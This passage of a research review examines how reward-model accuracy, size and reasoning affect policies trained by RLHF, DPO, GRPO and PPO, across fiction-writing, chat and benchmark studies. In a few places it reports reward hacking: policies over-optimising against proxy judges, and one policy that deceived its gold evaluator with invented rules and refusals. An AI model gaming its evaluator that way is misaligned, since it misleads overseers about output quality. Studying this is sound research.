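| 4 billion | 4 billion | +141 | 93 to 189 | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +25 | −18 to 88 | 54% |
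| 4 billion | 14 billion | +193 | 134 to 257 | 75% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +243 | 189 to 343 | 80% |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the gap excludes zero. The intervals reflect only the choice of comparisons behind the ratings and leave out variation between training runs, so the gaps of 24 and 25 points are too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

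With the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, the gap grew steadily with policy size, from −19 points for the smallest policy to +243 for the largest. A more capable policy may find the reasoning judge's faults sooner. The reasoning runs also lost more of their gains by the end of training, falling an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the answer-only runs.

One run with a 4-billion policy and a 4-billion reasoning judge shows plain over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they cannot be set against those in the tables.)

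### Reasoning or training method

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by GRPO, so the experiment cannot establish whether reasoning itself makes a judge worse at training policies.

Supervised fine-tuning corrects the verdict directly, whereas GRPO, as used here, rewards the whole analysis whenever the final letter is right. With two options, a poor analysis will often reach the right letter by luck, and training then reinforces it. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge may learn arguments that work for human-written stories but become unreliable when the policy's stories change, though they did not test this hypothesis.

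A bonus was also meant to reward reasoning judges for reaching the right verdict in both orders of the stories, but it had almost no effect. It doubled the reward of every correct analysis in a group, and GRPO cancelled the change by rescaling rewards within the group. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0. The judges therefore had no separate incentive to ignore the order of the stories.

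The chat experiment with gpt-oss-120b as gold evaluator provides evidence that the training method matters. Liu and colleagues first taught their reasoning judges to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then trained them with GRPO. Skipping the imitation stage barely changed a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold evaluator, which fell from 85.9 to 85.1 out of 100. But the policies trained with the GRPO-only judges over-optimised much like those trained with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were also trained with GRPO alone, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

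The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate short, medium and long reasoning, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge over-optimised more severely than those trained with the medium one, and neither judge matched the long-reasoning one on average. These results call for considerable caution, because the policy that the gold evaluator rated so highly had learned to deceive it with invented rules and refusals. A judge that imitates the evaluator's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so the same tricks would work on both.

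In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that judges can be right for the wrong reasons. They split experts' explanations of their preferences into separate points and counted how many appeared in a judge's reasoning. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second response, partly because the first omitted the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response, but the larger o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Without checking the length, o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading that promised under 100 characters.

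When Wang and colleagues trained judges on verdicts alone, the judges' reasons matched the experts' less well. Rewarding a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were good raised the match from 25% to 37%, and policies trained with that judge scored 7% higher in creative writing on Arena Hard v2. This supports the idea that GRPO on verdicts was the weak point. However, the benchmark uses a language model as judge, and it is the same one that gave high scores to the deceptive refusals. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also found that models often pick the preferred answer while giving a flawed critique. This mismatch was rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

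Whether reasoning improves accuracy on fiction depends on the training. In LitBench, reward models that answered directly reached 78% accuracy on the Reddit votes, and adding reasoning copied from GPT-4.1 lowered this to 72%. Models that reasoned improved steadily with size, reaching 74%, but size made no significant difference to generative models that answered directly. Raychev and colleagues likewise found that copying a larger model's reasoning raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy only from 60.0% to 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

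Benchmarks of finished reward models also give conflicting results. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), trained annotators scored creative writing in English and Chinese, and the texts were paired so that both were of similar length and had no obvious errors. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, close to guessing, while the best reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 81.8% in English. But two other reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored only 56.8% and 62.5%, so reasoning can't fully explain the difference. In *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar model did slightly better on writing (67.7%) than on reasoning tasks (65.9%), while a generative model did worse on writing (62.4%) than on reasoning (65.7%).

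*Beyond Correctness* also reports that a scalar model with 27 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion. The Chinese results support this, at 51.2% and 52.0%. The English results are doubtful because the 27-billion model's listed scores are identical to those of an unrelated 7-billion model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

### Stopping the judge's training early

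Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. Its accuracy rose throughout:

| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the judge from step 300, although it was 3.1 points less accurate. Both had the same size, format and training method, so these can't explain the result. It fits the suggestion that the last part of GRPO training made the judge better at judging human-written stories but worse at judging the policy's stories.

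The result could also be chance. Ratings in these experiments sometimes changed a lot between neighbouring snapshots. In one comparison, a policy trained with a fully trained reasoning judge led a policy trained with an off-the-shelf one by 577 to 414 at step 450, but trailed by 501 to 542 ten steps later. With only one policy run per version of the judge, the experiment is a reason to try several versions before choosing one, but it doesn't establish that judges should stop training at about 79%.

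To follow that advice, a developer has to briefly train a policy with each version of the reward model and grade the results independently, because the reward model's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem beforehand.

### Equal error rates, different effects

Raychev and colleagues use a short piece of algebra to show how two judges with the same accuracy can have different effects. Take two stories that the policy has written, and call the one the gold evaluator prefers the better story. Let Δ measure how far training has shifted the policy towards it:

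Δ = log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))

Here π is the current policy and π₀ the policy before fine-tuning. The DPO loss for this pair depends on the judge's label:

loss with the correct label = −log σ(βΔ)

loss with the wrong label = −log σ(−βΔ)

Because σ(u) / σ(−u) = e^u, the second loss minus the first is exactly βΔ. The difference between their gradients is therefore

β × ∇Δ

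where ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to raise Δ fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each wrong label pushes the policy away from the better story and towards the worse one. The strength and direction of the push depend on the two stories.

Suppose two judges each mislabel 100 pairs, and ∇Δ has the same length for all of them. The first judge's errors have nothing in common, so the pushes point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, leaving a total about √100 = 10 times as large as a single push. The second judge's errors all favour stories that end with the narrator waking from a dream, so the pushes may nearly line up, for a total close to 100 times a single push. Both judges have the same accuracy, but training with the second teaches the policy to write dream endings.

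Two judges with the same accuracy may also leave different pairs for training, because pairs with contradictory verdicts are discarded. A judge that tends to choose the first story when both are long will give contradictory verdicts when their order is swapped. Those pairs will drop out, and the policy will learn mostly from short stories.

The algebra shows that accuracy alone can't determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that reasoning judges make the more harmful kind of error. Testing that would require the gradient for each mislabelled pair, and Raychev and colleagues did not keep the data needed to calculate it.

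### Stories that begin with the same line

Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot of the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge had the same opening line. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching run with a reasoning judge, although both kinds of judge led to a more uniform style.

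A reader who asked for several stories would notice at once that they begin with the same line, but the training method makes this repetition easy to miss. The judge compares two stories written for one prompt, so an opening line they share can't affect its choice. The gold evaluator reads only one of the policy's stories at a time, so it can't detect that hundreds of others start the same way.

Preference training is only part of the cause. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of published stories to four successive versions of one 32-billion-parameter model and compared its continuations with the originals. They measured how unevenly each story moves between topics, among other things, because human writers tend to dwell on one topic and then jump to another. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8% below the human level before any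 fine-tuning and 15% below after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Unevenness fell further with DPO. Conflict and surprise gave way to neutral sentences, and the differences in style between literary and amateur fiction shrank by more than 90% by the end of training.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of the Olmo 3 model and found that the data used earlier in training also affect how much a given training method reduces variety. Neither study varied the size of a reward model, so it remains unknown whether a larger one would preserve more variety. The shared opening line suggests that a higher gold rating is not evidence of preserved variety.

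### Whether readers would agree

Raychev and colleagues checked their main result with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model not used in training. It compared stories from the best snapshots of answer-only and reasoning runs, all with 4-billion-parameter policies, with no indication of which type of run produced each story.

| Judge used in training | Answer-only story preferred | Win rate predicted by the gold ratings |
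|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 68% |
| 14 billion | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 75% |

The 95% interval for the combined result, 42% to 63%, includes 50%, so the check does not confirm that the answer-only stories were better. The interval excludes the 75% that the gold ratings predict, which suggests that much of the advantage was specific to the gold evaluator. The larger judge's runs showed a preference for the answer-only stories, but 40 comparisons are too few to be sure of it.

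The gold evaluator may have favoured the answer-only runs because it is an answer-only model itself. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that, on stories unlike those in their training data, fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. If answer-only models share more of these preferences with one another, the policy would learn to write what those models prefer instead of what human readers prefer. Part of the benefit of size may also come from larger reward models resembling the evaluator more closely, as may have happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the evaluator's choices with those of its untuned version, on both human-written and policy-written stories, would help test this.

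The only human test of a reward model trained on these votes had a discouraging result. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowdworkers preferred the higher-scored story only 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart, and the same model had matched 78% of the votes on human-written stories, about the same as Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator. On five other benchmarks, mostly of edited or AI-written text, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

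The votes are an imperfect record of taste. Fein and colleagues note that humour, timing and an author's reputation can attract upvotes. In the paper's earlier version, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-class. Even a judge that predicted every vote correctly would have learned only what these readers upvote on a public forum, which may differ from what someone wants when they ask for a story.

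## How well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Several research teams have measured the accuracy of reward models and then trained policies with them. Low accuracy is a good sign that a reward model is too poor to use, but accuracy is a much worse guide for ranking reasonably good ones. Size can be an even worse guide when the reward models come from different developers. When visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on policies that were each trained with one of nine reward models, the policy trained with the largest, which had 340 billion parameters, was rated lowest.

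### Ten reward models with reversed labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They gave all ten the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold evaluator while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N with N = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty, and calculated

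share of possible gain = gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy / gain in gold score from optimising against the gold evaluator itself

If optimising against the gold evaluator raises the gold score by 2.0 and optimising against a proxy raises it by 1.2, the proxy's share of the gain is 0.6.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different gains. The coefficients are also uncertain, as an appendix gives 0.48 for PPO with the same reward models, again without a KL penalty.

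A developer who always picked the most accurate proxy would often have missed the best policy. Wen and colleagues averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the policy trained with the most accurate proxy. For PPO, the average was 0.52. It would be 1 if that policy always ranked first, 0.5 if it always ranked second, and about 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random from nine.

In another best-of-N test, the researchers varied the reward models' size instead of label noise, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on the same data. Accuracy predicted the outcome better among these models than among reward models trained on different amounts of data. The researchers suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar in accuracy for the differences to be meaningful.

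Accuracy would settle the matter if a proxy's score were simply the gold score plus random noise, with both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it reduces to a short formula:

share of a rise in proxy score that is real = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

At 65% accuracy, about 21% of any rise in the proxy score would also appear in the gold score. At 75% accuracy, half of it would, and at 90%, about nine-tenths. The actual reward models did not all follow this relationship. The gold score hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stricter when the gold evaluator was the reward model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold evaluator was the one trained with 15% of labels reversed. The amount of over-optimisation therefore differed greatly between some pairs of gold evaluator and proxy with similar accuracy.

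### Choosing the test pairs

Wen and colleagues found little benefit in testing a reward model only on answers from the policy it will train. Doing so raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64.

The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred answer ranked near the top by gold score and the rejected one came from the middle. For best-of-N, pairs from the middle and the bottom worked better. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO changing the policy more, so that the reward model soon has to compare good answers with one another. Anthropic's reward models had been least accurate on such pairs.

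The correlation also varied with the subject of the prompts. With best-of-N, accuracy on programming pairs correlated at 0.72 with the gain on programming prompts. With PPO, the gain on mathematics prompts correlated less with accuracy on mathematics pairs (0.15) than with accuracy on safety pairs (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO because they all change the same policy.

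Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers also simulated annotators who compared answers two at a time and sometimes made mistakes. With the number of comparisons held constant, the extra answers per prompt still helped with best-of-N but brought no significant advantage with PPO.

### An apparent contradiction about high accuracy

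Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small reward models, based on the Longformer network, to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to questions. They stopped training at different points to get reward models with accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

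The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three other reward models graded the policies, and they were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate reward models used in training. So a policy with a lower grade may not have been worse.

The comparison is also likely to favour a reward model of intermediate accuracy. Suppose ten reward models all train equally good policies and the grades differ only by chance. The most accurate reward model would then have the top-graded policy one time in ten, and the winner would usually be neither the most nor the least accurate. To show that high accuracy does harm, the researchers would need to repeat the training runs and find that the most accurate reward models consistently did worse.

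Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models overfit. This is possible. In the fiction experiment with a reasoning judge, a slightly less accurate version of the judge from earlier in its training also produced a better policy. But Chen and colleagues used one dataset and one reward model architecture, and did not vary the reward model's size, so their result can't show that a larger reward model's extra accuracy is harmful.

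Liu, Yi and colleagues (*Elephant in the Room*, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion with four existing reward models of about 7 billion parameters. They used each to train Alpaca-7B with PPO. Human annotators compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Reward model in Liu and colleagues | Accuracy | Policy's answer better | Equal | Policy's answer worse |
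|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Policies trained with more accurate reward models did better, but their gains weren't proportional to the gains in accuracy. Going from Ziya to Pythia raised accuracy by less than 2 points and the policy's wins by 22. Going from Pythia to Starling raised accuracy by 6 points and left the wins unchanged, although the policy lost less often.

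The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues included a reward model that was less accurate than guessing, which would probably have ranked last on almost any measure of quality. The four reward models came from different developers and also differed in their training data, so something other than accuracy may have made the policies better. The link between accuracy and policy quality is easy to see when accuracy varies widely, but other differences can hide it when all the reward models are fairly good.

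### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test against human judgement in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of nine popular reward models and had people compare the results.

The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena, and each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the answer at a randomly chosen rank, using the same rank for every reward model. They then trained a copy of the policy on each reward model's 8,000 pairs with ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, unlike the online version in the fiction experiment.

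For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers from the nine policies and three untuned Llama models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They cast 12,190 votes, and each model appeared in about 2,030 of them. Frick and colleagues converted the votes into Arena scores, which work like Elo ratings.

They also measured each reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes, excluding ties, between answers from 20 other chatbots. The table also shows each model's accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer, and how often it chose a correct answer over an incorrect one, averaged over five benchmarks.

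| Reward model in Frick and colleagues | Earlier votes | Votes for the shorter answer | Correct answers | Policy's Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70 billion | 66.6% | 55.8% | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene, 8 billion | 64.6% | 54.0% | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 62.1% | 45.8% | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias, 8 billion | 59.1% | 54.0% | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
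| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 60.6% | 56.8% | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (untuned policy) | – | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.4% | 54.7% | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork on Gemma 2, 27 billion | 56.6% | 54.5% | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 61.0% | 52.4% | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 59.3% | 62.7% | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

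All nine reward models were strong on RewardBench. Four of them clearly improved the policy, but another four left it about where it started. The best policy's 38-point lead over the untuned one means that people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time.

Plain accuracy predicted the Arena scores better than the other measures taken from the earlier votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, and the overall accuracies in the table have a correlation of 0.71 with the scores. With only nine policies, however, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation drops to 0.28 without the two Athene reward models, which Frick helped to develop. Accuracy was enough to identify the two best reward models but was a poor guide to the order of the other seven.

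Measures that average over many answers were much worse at predicting the quality of the trained policy. Frick and colleagues had each reward model rank the 20 chatbots by the scores of their answers, and compared this with the ranking from people's votes. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model produced the ranking closest to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained with it did no better than the untuned one. Errors on single answers can cancel out in an average over thousands, but each of them can put the wrong answer in a training pair.

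Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the differences between those scores were small and may have reflected how closely developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that doing well on RewardBench harms a reward model. NVIDIA later found only that higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to higher ArenaHard scores.

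A reward model's weakest category predicted the trained model's Arena score better than its average did. Frick and colleagues split the earlier votes into categories such as hard prompts, programming and mathematics. When they gave more weight to each reward model's lowest scores, the correlation with the Arena scores rose to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is reasonable, but they tried many measures on many categories with only nine policies, so some high correlations would appear by chance.

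### What the votes say about size

Across all nine reward models, size did not help predict the votes. The correlation between the logarithm of the parameter count and the Arena score was about −0.3. The reward models also differed in training data and base model, so this is not a controlled test of size, but it is a reason to be wary of simply choosing the largest one available.

Two families of reward models allow a closer comparison. The 70-billion-parameter Athene model led to a score 7 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter one did, but the intervals overlap heavily. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model led to a score 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter one did, a gap too large to attribute to the sampling of votes. In both families, the reward model that led to the higher score was also more accurate on earlier votes, though by only a point for InternLM2.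 The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model was more accurate on correct answers, even though it led to the lower score.

Length may explain part of this. A rule that favoured the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the earlier votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models managed. On votes where people had preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron-4 was the most accurate, yet its policy came last, while the smaller InternLM2 model was the least accurate and its policy came third. Larger reward models relied less on length in the WorldPM experiments, which may not help their policies with voters who like long answers. However, the link is weak across all nine models, and the votes don't show whether people liked the length itself or the extra detail in longer answers.

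The experiment also used the reward models to score only answers from the original policy, so the policy had no chance to move towards outputs that the reward models overrated. Frick and colleagues warn that methods such as PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

### Selecting answers and training with PPO

The *RewardBench 2* test requires a reward model to find the one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The models' average results on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

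The results with PPO were very different. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy called Tulu 3 with 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. Only the reward models with the lowest scores did clearly worse.

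The exceptions were reward models that did well on the benchmark but still failed to help. Many had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu 3. Both were built from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, so even a model fairly closely related to the policy can be a poor starting point. Changing the KL penalty did not fix the problem. The researchers recommend using the best reward model's training recipe on one's own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model.

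That advice may matter less for methods that use a fixed set of answers. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model trained a Llama policy better than three reward models built on Llama. The reward models scored a fixed set of the policy's answers, so a mismatch was less likely to cause harm.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy poorly predicted how well reward models performed in either use. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user with known requirements. Each question has two answers, one that meets the requirements and one that is well written but ignores them. The researchers measured the accuracy of six reward models on these pairs and used each model with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters. A language model checked the policy's answers against the user's requirements. The table shows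 scores averaged over three subject areas. Without a reward model, the policy scored 0.136.

| Reward model in Ma and colleagues | Accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
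| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |

The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues present this as an advance because the correlations for two earlier personalised benchmarks were 0.14 or less. With only six reward models, none of these figures is distinguishable from zero. Nearly all the disagreement between accuracy and policy quality comes from the smallest InternLM2 model, which was barely more accurate than guessing but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.7 and 0.9.

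The experiment is also a weak test of personal taste. The reward models received no information about the user, so they could be right only where a user's wishes matched general ideas of a good answer.

The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model again trained a much worse policy than the 7-billion-parameter one. Frick and colleagues had found the same with a different policy, a different training method and human voters. In both studies, the smaller model was also more accurate on preference pairs, so accuracy, unlike size, correctly predicted which model would train the better policy. But PPO had no KL penalty here, and scores varied widely between subjects, from 0.007 to 0.214 with the largest InternLM2 model, so some of these runs had probably collapsed.

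### Equal accuracy at different sizes

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models that reason before choosing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was almost the same on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on Frick and colleagues' human votes. The researchers used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

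Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' reasoning. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label and check whether the judge's reasoning agreed with it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but cites the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

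Size doesn't explain the unsound reasons, since another 32-billion-parameter judge, RM-R1-Qwen-32B, gave unsound reasons for only 33% of its correct verdicts. Training on verdicts alone can improve accuracy while making unsound reasons more common. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% and its share of unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. When the researchers also rewarded sound reasons, the share fell to 29% and accuracy rose to 76.3%.

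The collapse may also partly reflect a mismatch between judge and policy like the one *RewardBench 2* found, since Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy and RRM-32B is a separately trained judge. With only two judges, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasons' quality from the effect of the match with the policy.

In programming experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler reward model trained a better policy than the general-purpose, 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, despite scoring lower on RM-Bench (78.8 compared with 81.5). RM-Bench covers several subjects, but the policy needed accurate scores only for programs. Within the CodeScaler family, larger reward models trained better policies.

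### What to measure before choosing a reward model

A developer can start by measuring the reward model's accuracy, but the test pairs should resemble the intended use. The prompts should come from the same source as the training prompts, and the labels from the people whose judgement matters. For PPO, most of the preferred answers should be among the best that the policy can write, because accuracy on easy pairs predicts little about the results of later training.

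A reward model's score in its weakest category deserves as much attention as its average score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) supports testing qualities separately. It measures how well reward models represent six kinds of preference and reports that the results correlate strongly with the quality of the trained policies. Comparing each reward model with a rule that always picks the longer answer takes almost no effort and would have revealed weaknesses in three of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used.

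Small differences in accuracy are not worth acting on. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Even when measured precisely, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises the metric's underlying assumption that every disagreement with the true preference is harmful. For a generative reward model, reading a sample of its reasons can reveal faults that don't show in its verdicts.

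If the reward model will only select answers, a best-of-N test on the actual tasks measures its effect directly. If it will train a policy, the developer should do a short training run with each of the few remaining candidates, using the intended policy, prompts and method, and repeat the runs where possible. The developer can't compare the candidates by the reward they give. In Liu and colleagues' study of four reward models, the one that gave the highest average reward during training produced the worst policy, and the one that gave the lowest produced the best.

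Collecting human votes on the resulting policies is practical at this stage because only a few policies are left. A developer needs roughly 800 votes comparing two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time. That is about the margin between Frick and colleagues' best policy and the untuned one.

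## Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Preference accuracy measures only which of two outputs a reward model scores higher, but PPO and GRPO also use the size of the gap between the scores. Razin and colleagues used this difference to prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can train it quickly. However, GRPO rescales the scores, which removes much of this effect. A sequel from April 2026, by largely the same team, shows that some of a reward model's mistakes don't harm the policy and that a few even help it.

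### Reward variance and the speed of learning

For a given prompt and policy, let V be the average score of the policy's outputs. The reward variance is the average, over those outputs, of

(r(x, y) − V)²

The variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn outputs, so it depends mostly on outputs that the policy is likely to produce. If a reward model scores one brilliant answer 1 and everything else 0, and the policy produces that answer once in a million attempts, the variance is only about 0.000001.

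A language model turns adjustable numbers called logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, every possible output has its own logit, and the gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of output y is

π(y) × (r(x, y) − V)

Training raises the logit of an output that scores above average, and raises it faster if the policy already produces that output often. When reward variance is close to zero, every output is either rare or has a score close to the average. All the gradients are then small, so the policy hardly changes.

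Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The limit holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score, whatever the reward model's accuracy. The proof has to show that the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient can change, are small too, because a gradient that is small at the start could otherwise grow rapidly once training begins.

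A companion theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. The first ranks every pair of outputs correctly but gives all the likely outputs nearly the same score, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second gives a high score to a single good output and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, the second model's accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet the policy soon learns to write the good output if it already had a reasonable chance of writing it. The proof assumes a separate logit for every output and exact gradients, and neither assumption holds for a real language model.

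### An example with three outputs

Suppose a policy produces three outputs equally often. Reward model A ranks all three correctly, but reward model B ranks the second-best output below the worst.

| Invented example | Worst output | Middle output | Best output | Correct pairs | Reward variance | Gradient on the best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
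| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.003 |
| Reward model B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.187 | 0.2 |

With A, the average score is 0.51, so the gradient on the best output is 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003. With B, the average is 0.4 and the gradient is 1/3 × 0.6, or 0.2, which is 60 times as large. At the start of training, the true reward rises 40 times as fast with B as with A.

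The difference matters only to methods that use the size of the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Online DPO uses only the reward model's choice between two outputs, so A would train a better policy than B would. Low variance therefore can't explain why the more accurate reasoning judges trained worse fiction writers. The DPO gradient identity in that study suggests that the direction of the errors is the cause instead.

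### The experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. They trained five proxy reward models, all starting from the policy, so size was constant. The proxies differed in the share of training prompts for which the comparisons used the policy's own outputs instead of answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth, artificial reward model copied the gold evaluator's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt but removes nearly all the variance on the scaled prompts.

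The researchers scaled each reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of one across 5,000 outputs for 500 prompts. A variance of 0.63 in the table therefore means that about 63% of the variation in scores was between outputs for the same prompt, and the rest was between prompts.

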